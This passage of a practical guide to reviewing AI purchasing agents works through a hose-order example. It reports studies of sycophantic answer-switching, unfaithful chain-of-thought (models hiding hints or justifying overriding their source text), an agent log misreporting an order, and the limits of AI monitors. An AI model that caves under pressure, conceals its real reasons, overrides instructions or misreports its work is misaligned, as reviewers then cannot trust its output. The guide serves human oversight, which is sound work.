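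Suppose a model gets a share *a* of its answers right at first. When challenged, it drops a share *k* of the right answers and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, so its accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to drop, so a challenge raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B.

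Suppose the invented purchasing agent, which is wrong 5% of the time, reacted to "Are you sure?" exactly as Qwen3-4B did:

| Recommendations that the buyer challenges | Right before the challenge | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising ones | 61% | 70% |
| All of them | 95% | 84% |
| Unsurprising ones | 98% | 85% |

Asking "Are you sure?" about every order would triple this agent's errors. If a model dropped only 1% of its right answers when asked and still corrected 43% of its wrong ones, the break-even accuracy, above which asking adds errors, would rise to about 98%. Few businesses know these rates for their own agent, so they can't tell whether the question would add or remove errors. Asking about a specific fact is safer.

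The length allowed for the reply mattered a great deal. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens, or about 70 words, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and the gain in accuracy disappeared. A buyer who challenges an agent but demands a one-line answer may therefore cause it to abandon right answers without making it more accurate overall. High confidence gave only limited protection, because even with long replies the model abandoned 11.3% of the right answers in which it had been at least 90% confident.

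*Not One Belief* (2026) also found that empty challenges turned right answers into wrong ones, but its results were less favourable because neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong answers. The kind of question may explain the difference. Extra reasoning can fix a faulty calculation, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. If so, a challenge is more likely to correct an arithmetic mistake in the hose order than to reveal a shipment missing from the records.

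Repeating an opinion makes an agent more likely to agree with it, even if it is wrong. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they had shown they could answer correctly. The models changed more of their correct answers when the user pressed a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user gave it once. If an agent agrees to 1,000 hoses after the buyer has asked for 1,000 four times, its agreement is not evidence that 1,000 is the right quantity.

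*FIGS* (2026) tested eight of the leading models of autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns and found that they were still often sycophantic. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven became more likely to give cold or paternalistic replies, and about half of these new failures were severe. The results cover sycophancy in general, so they don't show how often these models would abandon a correct order quantity.

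### What explanations do to people's judgment

The person reading the agent's replies can also make mistakes, even when the agent's position never changes.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when that was to reject. Both AI groups outperformed those without AI, but the written reasons increased compliance without improving the decisions. The paper attributes the agreement to persuasive and consistent explanations.

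Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a consultancy's account of the experiment, reports that bare recommendations brought evaluators closer to the judgment of four experts, and that adding reasons removed that gain. This harsher finding conflicts with the researchers' own abstract, which deserves more weight. In both accounts, decisions were no better with reasons than with bare recommendations. Okoone adds that reasons for a rejection led evaluators to turn down more proposals that the experts wanted to keep. The abstract more cautiously mentions evidence that this may happen to unconventional ideas with high potential.

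An explanation is therefore useful to the buyer only if it leads to a check. The buyer is more likely to approve 600 after an explanation that merely makes it sound sensible, whether or not it is right.

An explanation can't help people who skip it. Alex Chan's loan experiment had 2,512 online participants, according to Recruiting News Network. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% chose to see the AI system's risk scores but only about 45% chose to see its reasons. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, participants with a bonus for repayment were hardly more likely than others to skip the reasons. They had been avoiding what the explanation might reveal about discrimination, not extra information in general. A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on low stock has a similar reason not to ask why an order is small.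 Making the five questions a fixed part of the procedure for large orders removes that choice.

Chan's second experiment shows that people can become less willing to seek an explanation when it becomes more useful. An AI system had labelled a loan "high risk", perhaps because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years on a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants who knew that the label rested on the gap could now discount the label. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through this reasoning.

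The buyer could make the same mistake. Suppose the buyer has heard that the supplier's drivers are on strike. The buyer may not see that this affects an order for 600 until the agent explains that the number depends on a shipment from that supplier. The more the buyer knows that the agent doesn't, the more useful it is to ask which fact most affects the result.

There is some evidence that explanations can protect people from bad advice. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 200 people each judged 12 cars as worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from a machine-learning program. The researchers altered the program's inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of a car had contributed to the program's answer.

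Participants who found the program more transparent trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both made them more likely to give up a right judgment for its wrong one. Perceived transparency also had a direct effect in the opposite direction, but it was smaller. In the study's statistical model, the direct effect was −0.255 and the indirect effects added up to +0.428, for a total of +0.173.

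These effects operate through participants' ratings of transparency, which the explanations raised only modestly. The correlation between simply seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was about 0.1, too weak to establish a difference in a group this size. The program was also an older kind that could not answer questions.

Matschak and colleagues suggest that people record their own judgment before they see an explanation. The buyer can write "1,000, because we usually order 1,000 and have none in stock" in a few seconds. If the buyer later approves 600, the note shows which fact changed the decision. If no fact changed it, the buyer was simply persuaded by the agent.

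### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An agent's explanation may be true and checkable but still not be the reason for its recommendation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Much of their work is about chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that many models write before they answer.

One way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint in a question and see whether the model's explanation mentions using it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which hints changed models' answers but the written reasoning never mentioned them. Some models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected the answer.

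Another test is to delete a step from the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had special training in reasoning, 74–88% were necessary on five of the six tasks. A low figure means that a reader can't assume each step mattered, but it doesn't prove the explanation false, because a model may have several good reasons for an answer and still reach it when one is removed.

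Written reasoning can also make a departure from instructions look responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models whose task was to stay faithful to a source text. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning on sources that ran against its own judgment, the model called the source misinformation or otherwise justified overriding it. GPT-4o's most common failure was overriding the source without mentioning it in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful, at 81%. A purchasing agent could similarly decide that a stock record looks wrong and use its own estimate, so the buyer should ask whether the agent set aside or adjusted any data.

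Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that a model may leave out an influential cue because its written reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. The distinction matters for judging whether a model is misleading people, but it matters less to the buyer, who doesn't see the reason either way. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, which leaves even less to read.

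The calculation with no hoses in transit is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation of its reasoning. If removing the shipment changes the order from 600 to 1,000, the shipment affects the result. The buyer should run the test in a new conversation, so that the agent can't try to match its earlier answer. Even then, the test shows only that the agent used the shipment in its calculation, not that the shipment exists.

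### How a well-behaved model responds

Developers have published guidance that covers both ways a challenge can go wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users or always agree with them. It also states that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome and to express no more confidence than the evidence supports. It also rules out manipulation, so a model should try to change someone's mind only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument.

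For the hose order, this guidance means the agent's reply should depend on the buyer's objection. If the buyer says only that 600 looks wrong, the agent should check its figures again. If it finds no error, it should keep 600 and give the shipment as the reason, without apologizing or adding statistics.

If the buyer says that the supplier cancelled the shipment yesterday, the agent should change its recommendation to 1,000. It should also point out that the delivery list still shows the 400 hoses, so that somebody can correct it before the agent's next order. If the buyer insists on 1,000 without giving a reason, the agent should state its disagreement once and leave the decision to the buyer. It should not pretend to have changed its mind, because a record of false agreement would mislead anyone who reviews the order later.

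A business can write these rules into the agent's standing instructions, but it should test whether they work. The accuracy instruction in *FIGS* reduced sycophancy in all eight models. But when Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the instruction had no measurable effect.

### Wording that doesn't give away the wanted answer

A question can reveal the answer the buyer hopes for, and an agent that tends to please will then supply it. The buyer can ask for the same information without the hint by wording the question neutrally.

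| Wording that reveals a preference | Neutral wording |
|---|---|
| "Isn't 600 far too low?" | "Calculate the April order again from stock, incoming deliveries and expected sales. Show each figure." |
| "Are you sure?" | "Check each figure against its source. List any errors, or state that you found none." |
| "We always order 1,000." | "Give the best case for 600 and the best case for 1,000. Which fact would decide between them?" |
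| "The shipment is definitely coming, isn't it?" | "What are the shipment's reference number, current status and estimated arrival date?" |

The second neutral wording allows the agent to report that nothing is wrong, whereas "Find the mistake" assumes there is one and could lead the agent to invent it. The third mentions the buyer's usual figure but gives both quantities equal weight. According to Okoone, the researchers behind the evaluator experiment propose testing a similar design, in which the system presents reasons both to accept and to reject. Walsh reports that the researchers who studied the consultants recommend asking for neutral, academic replies instead of confident, narrative ones.

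A buyer can word a challenge neutrally and still include facts. "The supplier's email of 3 March lists 300 hoses, not 400. Recalculate the order" is a good challenge because it gives the agent new evidence and names the source. The agent should now recommend 700. "My manager thinks 600 is ridiculous" only adds pressure.

When the answer matters a great deal, the buyer can ask "Why might 600 be too low?" in one new conversation and "Why might 600 be too high?" in another. A good agent will name real risks in both, such as a late shipment in the first and a cold, wet April in the second, and still recommend about the same quantity. If it recommends 1,000 in the first and 300 in the second, the wording of the question is changing its recommendation.

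These wordings are based on the experiments on pressure and explanation, which did not test them on purchasing agents. A business can try them on past orders for which it already knows the right quantity. For the hose order, the most useful answer they can draw out is the shipment's reference number, which the buyer can check with the supplier.

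## Checking the agent's work against the evidence

The buyer can use the shipment's reference number to look up the one fact on which the order for 600 hoses depends. This lookup is the central step in a five-step check that suits most changes an agent proposes or makes. The buyer only has to find the record most likely to prove the agent wrong, not read everything the agent did.

1. Write down what a correct result must satisfy, before rereading the agent's reasons. For the hoses, stock on hand, plus deliveries that will arrive in time, plus the new order should equal expected April sales of 1,000.
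2. Pick the claim that matters most, meaning one that nobody has confirmed and that would change the result a great deal if it were false. The buyer can see that the shelf is empty and agrees that customers will want 1,000 hoses. That leaves the 400 incoming hoses.
3. Open the source record for that claim. This is the record that people update when the fact changes, not a list or summary copied from it. For the shipment, it is the delivery record in the purchasing system.
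4. Compare the system before and after the agent's work. The only difference should be one new draft order for 600 hoses.
5. Test one unusual case to which the buyer already knows the answer.

The buyer opens the delivery record and finds that the supplier cancelled all 400 hoses on 28 March. The right order is therefore 1,000, and approving 600 would have cost the distributor £2,400 in missed sales.

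The agent had relied on the list of incoming deliveries that the purchasing system compiles every night. The list includes each delivery's quantity and estimated arrival date but not its status, so a cancelled delivery looks the same as one on its way. The agent subtracted correctly and described its source accurately. The list was only a few hours old, so asking about the age of the data did not reveal the problem. The only clue in the agent's replies was that it had found no confirmed arrival date.

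To see how far the fault extends, the buyer asks for a trial calculation for an unusual case, a sprinkler with expected sales of 200, no stock and a cancelled delivery of 50. The answer should be 200, but the agent proposes 150. Every product with a cancelled delivery is therefore at risk, so the buyer needs to check more than the hose order.

### Where checks go wrong

People who miss an agent's error have usually checked its work in some way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made an automatic test fail in two, and contained an error that passed the test in the other two. The instructions stated that the test covered only basic functions.

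Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed an error as when they had fixed one.

The researchers traced how far each participant's checking got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
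| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors without a targeted check. The largest drop is between the top two rows. In 23 tasks, participants did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. Writing down the requirements and picking one claim to check should help, because these steps turn "check the order" into a specific question, such as whether these 400 hoses are coming.

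A check has to be specific to be useful. In one task, the code had to add up members' charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. The supplied example might not reveal this error, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the error and did not recognise it. Writing down the expected result before checking, such as "the balance should be zero", should make a balance of £40 harder to overlook, although the study did not test this. After the researchers showed participants their results halfway through, participants checked no more often but aimed their checks better, and they fixed 51% of the silent errors, up from 28%. Practice may account for part of that improvement.

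Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average, and unsuccessful ones took 5.8. Reviewers spent some of the extra time repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more errors. It does suggest that a business shouldn't expect reviewers to do as well in five minutes as they would in eleven.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came straight after a task with a failed test, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and task difficulty varied widely, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Overall, participants did about as well before seeing their first failed test as afterwards (39% and 40%). The researchers call the pattern suggestive. If it holds, a distributor can't rely on last month's mistake to keep its buyers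 alert, and a set checking procedure is safer.

### The record behind the result

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested people's reviews of tasks closer to office work, which an agent had carried out in Google Sheets and Slack. In one task, the agent treated a fictional place in a CV as a real European location. In another, it read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones before updating the spreadsheet.

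Participants who looked only at the finished output caught the error in 1 of 10 cases. Those who also looked at the agent's workflow caught it in 4 of 8. Those who compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, caught it in 17 of 23, or 74%. The counts are small, and the participants who chose to compare sources may have been more careful to begin with. Still, it makes sense that comparing sources would help with errors like the one in the hose order, since a draft order for 600 looks the same whether 600 is right or wrong.

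The second source has to be independent of the agent. If the buyer asks the agent to confirm the shipment, it may read the same nightly list and give the same answer. The delivery record is better, and the supplier's own cancellation notice is better still, because information can be lost each time it is copied.

Checking only at the end also makes oversight depend on a single check, as *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) points out. The paper describes a spreadsheet agent whose steps users could follow and steer, and users found the results easier to understand. That doesn't show that they caught more errors, but the distributor could borrow the idea with little effort. The agent could display its three inputs (stock 0, incoming 400, expected sales 1,000) and wait for the buyer's approval before drafting the order. The buyer would then check three numbers first,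 which is easier than checking an order with a page of reasons attached.

### Why a sensible process proves little

The trace of the hose order shows a sensible sequence of steps, and the agent would have taken the same steps if the shipment had been real. The multiplier used for surprise applies here too. If wrong orders come from a sensible process about as often as right ones do, the multiplier is about 1, and seeing a sensible process barely changes the chance of an error.

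*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports people making this mistake. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its steps and screenshots.

In the opening study, participants gave the agent tasks and judged the results. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error was estimating the youth price when the agent could not find it. This happened six times, and only three of the affected participants noticed.

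The researchers then tried three ways of summarising finished work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they spotted 65% but took longer. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often gave the agent's method as their reason, and one wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

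For the last study, the team linked the checklist to the trace and compared this new display with the standard one:

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped participants find errors faster, but accuracy differed by only four percentage points, or two answers out of 48. The display also made participants more confident when they missed errors. With only 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain.

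The design of the checklist may explain the extra confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, which made the mistake more convincing. Participants also tended to check the parts with clear answers, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic in the hose order would not reveal a problem, because the arithmetic is correct.

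The buyer should therefore write the requirements themselves and tick each one only after seeing its source record. A list of the agent's assumptions is still useful, as some participants used one to find errors. An assumption such as "400 hoses will arrive by 12 April" would stand out more in that list than in the middle of a trace.

### What the agent actually changed

An agent's report of a change is not proof that it made the change. In the opening Magentic-UI study, one participant ordered a pizza and added two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The participant could have found the error by opening the basket.

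Comparing the system before and after the agent's work can also uncover changes nobody asked for. Suppose the purchasing agent, expecting 400 hoses on 12 April, had also set the distributor's website to accept advance orders for that date. A buyer who checked only the draft order would see nothing wrong, but customers would be paying for hoses that no supplier was sending.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. The reviewer can then judge related changes as a whole and has fewer approval requests to answer. People who answer one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving.

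The buyer needs to repeat the comparison after each correction. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used agents regularly. Developers who asked an agent to fix one fault felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts. A list of changes since the last version makes that second review much shorter.

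### Software that suggests where to look

The most important claim is easy to pick out in an order with three inputs, but much harder when an agent has worked for hours and left a record too long for a person to read. One solution is a monitor, a second AI system that reads the record and points out which decisions the person should verify.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models as monitors of programming work. One test used 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw only the record up to that objection and had to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

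The researchers also built a method that organises the record before the monitor reads it. Software that uses no AI splits the record into pieces, notes where each came from, and groups them by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied. For the hose order, one group would hold the buyer's request, the agent's reading of the nightly list and its statement that 400 hoses were on the way. The monitor can then point the buyer to the exact entry instead of giving a general warning.

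The method helped all eight models find evidence in these sessions, by three to 12 percentage points. Even so, the best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in only 61% of sessions, up from 55% with the unorganised record. Three models that read the unorganised record found evidence, on average, in 67% of the sessions with the shortest records but in 42% of those with the longest. The method raised the 42% to about 53%.

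A warning from a monitor is therefore a good reason to open a source record, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that all is well. A monitor that reads only the agent's record also can't detect facts missing from that record. It could report that the agent relied on the nightly list without checking the delivery's status, but it couldn't detect that the supplier had cancelled.

Sun and colleagues also tried their method on five research tasks carried out by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent's test of its connection to an outside service had passed only because it reused a stored reply. With the monitoring method in place, the agent found no live request in its records and told the user that the connection remained unverified. Without it, the agent disclosed none of the main problems in the five tasks. Five tasks are too few to show how often the method would work.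 The stored reply presents the same problem as the nightly list, because a check against a stored copy can pass long after the facts have changed.

### How much one person can review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, developers were proposing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

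The company kept up mainly by letting AI tools do more of the reviewing:

| Share of code changes that received | Before | April 2026 or shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period, and the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65. That increase of about two thirds was only slightly larger than the increase in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

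The quality measures held steady, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a fault, so that measure could miss errors nobody has noticed. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully. The study covers one company with generous AI budgets, and it measured code, not purchase orders.

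The distributor can work out its own limit. Suppose the buyer has two hours a day for checks that take half an hour each, which is enough for four. If the agent proposes 40 orders a day, about 8% of them, or about three, will be surprising at the invented rates used earlier. The buyer can check all three and one order from the random sample. If the agent proposes 80 orders a day, about six will be surprising, so two will go unchecked each day and there will be no time for the random sample.

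He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity along with output. A business should set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance what can go through without human review, and keep track of what people no longer check. If the distributor doubles the agent's orders, it will have to find another two hours a day for checking, make each check quicker or accept more unchecked orders. If management does not choose, the buyer will probably end up approving more orders without checking them properly.

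Mitchell and colleagues suggest using software to check whatever requires no judgement. A simple rule that stops any order relying on a cancelled delivery would have caught the hose error before the buyer saw it, and would leave the half-hour checks for questions such as whether customers will want 1,000.

### From code to purchase orders

Much of this evidence comes from programming, where checking is unusually easy. A programmer can run hundreds of tests in seconds and use standard tools to see every line an agent has changed and restore the old version, but few purchasing departments have anything comparable.

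Even with these tools, the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed settled for reviews that were good enough. They took four shortcuts, each of which has an obvious counterpart in purchasing:

| What developers did | What a buyer might do | What the buyer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the agent's plan as an account of what it did | Approve an order because the method sounds right | The method was right, but the delivery was not coming |
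| Treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct | Approve an order because the ordering system accepted it | The system accepts 600 as readily as 1,000 |
| Skimmed the work for anything odd | Glance down the day's list of orders | 150 sprinklers instead of 200 does not look odd |
| Trusted the agent in areas they did not know | Accept a first order from a new supplier | Nobody has a usual figure to compare it with |

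One developer also gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when they agreed. But two purchasing agents that both read the nightly list would agree on 600 because they share a source. The interviews were held in the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, so the findings show that these shortcuts exist but not how common they are. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review than long ones.

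Participants in the Dissanayake study reviewed code, but the planted mistakes would be familiar in any office. Besides ignoring refunds, the agent kept an out-of-date reading for a machine and dropped people from one class list because they had already appeared on another. Participants could find the faulty line by reading the code, but a buyer can't inspect a language model that way, so comparing the result with outside records matters more.

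Failures also take longer to appear in purchasing. A programmer learns of a failed test within seconds, but an order for 600 hoses would seem fine until they sold out, about 18 days into April. By then the buyer would have approved hundreds of other orders. If a visible failure does sharpen people's attention, buyers will get that benefit rarely and late.

Buyers have an advantage over programmers because other organisations keep records of their transactions. The supplier has a record of what it cancelled, the carrier of what it collected and the bank of what it paid. Accountants have long relied on such records. In a three-way match, staff compare the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's invoice before they pay. An agent may misread these documents, but its mistakes don't alter the supplier's copy.

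A business can also write its own tests. A programmer's test is essentially an unusual case with the right answer written beside it, and the buyer can already use the sprinkler order as one. The distributor can add a late delivery, a customer order that two people each entered and a return that cancels out a sale. It can then rerun all the tests whenever its software supplier updates the agent or someone changes the nightly list.

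## Accepting, correcting or overriding a recommendation

The buyer knows that the supplier has cancelled the 400 hoses and that the right order is 1,000. It is usually better to correct the list that caused the error and ask the agent to recalculate than to type 1,000 over its 600. This takes a few minutes longer and gives the same number, but it can also correct recommendations that the buyer hasn't looked at.

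### Five possible responses

After checking a recommendation, a reviewer can respond in five ways:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The check found no fault, and another check would cost more than it saves | The delivery record shows 400 hoses on a lorry, so the buyer approves 600 |
| Correct an input and rerun | A fact the agent used is wrong or missing | The buyer removes the cancelled delivery from the list and asks for a new order |
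| Run a small trial | Nobody knows the answer, and a test is cheap and easy to stop | The buyer tries a lower price for one week |
| Override | The reviewer knows a decisive fact and can't get it into the system in time | The supplier stops taking orders in five minutes |
| Escalate | The decision is beyond the reviewer's authority or knowledge | A first order from a new supplier costs £50,000 |

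A recommendation that passes a check may still be wrong. At the invented rates used earlier, 39 in 100 surprising orders are wrong and a check finds half of the errors, so about 81 orders pass and about 19 of those (24%) are wrong. With £2,400 at stake on each order, a second check that also finds half of the errors would save an average of 24% × ½ × £2,400, or about £288. The second check has to use different evidence, because rereading the same record would give the same result. When no further check is worth its cost, the buyer should accept the order, however odd it looks, because about three quarters of the surprising orders that pass are right.

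Trials suit prices better than seasonal orders, because each season comes only once a year. Suppose the agent recommends cutting the price of a hose connector from £20 to £18. Each connector costs the distributor £12, so its profit on each would fall from £8 to £6. If it now sells 100 a week, it would have to sell at least 134 to earn more than before. Weekly sales of 100 vary by about ten either way by chance, so one ordinary week is enough to tell 100 from 134. For a connector that sells four a week, an equally clear trial would take 25 weeks, and by then the season would be over. The nearest thing to a trial for an order is to buy part of it now and the rest once early sales are in.

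Overriding is right when the reviewer knows a fact as decisive as Meehl's broken leg and has no time to give it to the agent. However, *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports an online experiment in which people followed an algorithm's recommendations more often when they could adjust them, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse.

Escalation sends the case to someone with more authority or knowledge. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard, also allows a reviewer to abstain. This matters because a buyer who can only approve or reject an order will sometimes approve one they don't understand.

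Software can also escalate cases, and how well it picks them matters as much as the agent's accuracy. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that two agents with similar success rates can lead to very different results once people review some of the work. Suppose two agents each get 90 of 100 orders right, and the software sends 20 of each agent's orders to a buyer, who decides 95% of them correctly. If the 20 include eight of the agent's ten errors, about 97 orders end up right. If they include only two, the average for a random choice, about 91 do. A business can compare escalation rules without new runs by applying each rule to saved runs of the agent's past work.

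### Correcting the list and rerunning the agent

The buyer removes the cancelled delivery from the list of incoming goods and reruns the agent, which now has nothing to subtract and orders 1,000 hoses.

If the buyer had typed 1,000 instead, the list would still show 400 hoses on the way. When the agent planned for May, it would subtract them again and propose another order 400 short. The sprinkler order would also stay 50 short, since nobody had overridden it.

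The purchasing system compiles the list again every night, so it will put the cancelled delivery back after the buyer's correction. Someone has to change how the system compiles the list so that it leaves out cancelled deliveries. Until then, any order that relies on an incoming delivery may be wrong, and the buyer needs to be able to hold all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers have authority to pause a workflow, stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back changes that have not yet taken effect.

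A rerun can also change things that were already right. To address this, the spreadsheet agent in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* lets a user correct a single step, then revises only what that step changed. If later steps depend on the correction, the software regenerates them as a separate branch and keeps the old version so the user can compare the two. The designers added branches because users hesitated to intervene when they couldn't predict how a change would affect later steps.

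An input correction has to be a fact with a source. A buyer who wants 1,000 hoses could get the agent to propose them by raising expected April sales to 1,400, since 1,400 − 400 = 1,000. The order would be right, but the records would contain two false numbers, and the agent might use the inflated forecast to order too many hose reels. This override disguised as a correction would also be harder to find later than an openly recorded one.

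*Atria Dawn* (2026) analysed 769 task records from 56 people who were developing an AI model with the help of agents. The agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people guided the work through feedback and made most of the final decisions. The study describes how one AI laboratory divides the work, but it doesn't show that this gives better results than people taking over from the agent.

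### Two experiments in spare-parts shops

Two field experiments in car-parts retailing offer the best evidence on whether people should correct a system's inputs or replace its outputs. Both tested forecasting and stock algorithms, not AI agents.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer whose software flagged poorly performing products for removal from its shops. The company's merchants, who choose what the shops stock, could override the software. They did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, some shops followed the merchants' overrides, while a random selection of others followed the software's original recommendations. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, and the overrides reduced profit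 by 5.77%.

The overrides raised profit on products that were new to the market by more than 23%, but they hurt overall because most car parts are older. New parts have no sales history for software to learn from, but merchants can learn about demand by talking to manufacturers. Manufacturers know early which parts are in demand because dealers buy from them while cars are under warranty.

In the second experiment, merchants could change the demand forecast, but the algorithm still decided how much to stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that these changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

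A likely explanation is that a merchant who corrects a forecast adds one piece of knowledge and leaves the rest of the calculation alone. For example, a merchant who hears from a supplier that garages are asking for a new brake part can correct the demand forecast. The number to put in each shop also depends on margins, storage costs and existing stock, which the software can weigh for thousands of products at once. A merchant who overrules the final decision replaces that part of the calculation too.

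The experiments don't prove this, because neither compared the two methods directly. One involved removing products and the other involved setting stock levels. Merchants in the earlier trial could only rescue products that the software recommended dropping, so any reluctance to let a product go would have worsened their results. The software may also have differed, and people can improve a weak forecast more than a strong one. A fair test would take the same products and randomly decide whether merchants could edit the forecast or the final quantity.

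The second experiment also shows where adjustments are worth the effort. It covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele. The top fifth of products by the previous year's earnings produced about 97% of the total gain from adjustments. Adjustments reduced profit among some of the lower earners. Merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, so much of their effort brought little or no gain. The distributor's buyer should save most adjustments for new products and those that earn the most.

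### Why a well-meant adjustment can hurt

Adjusting a forecast improves it only if the adjustment goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original error. If the software forecasts sales of 1,000 hoses and customers will want 1,200, a buyer who adds 100 halves the error, and one who adds 200 removes it. Adding 500 makes the forecast 300 too high, which is worse than leaving it unchanged, even though the buyer was right that it was too low.

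The web appendix extends this to many products. Call the software's error ε and the merchant's adjustment η. The spread of the errors that remain, measured as a variance, is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and lower forecasts that are too high. Since var(η) is always positive, adjusting reduces the variance only if the covariance is below −½ var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was about 2,361 and the covariance was about −2,065, well below the threshold of −1,181, so the adjustments reduced the variance by about 1,768. Merchants with the same knowledge but less consistent adjustments could have made the forecasts worse.

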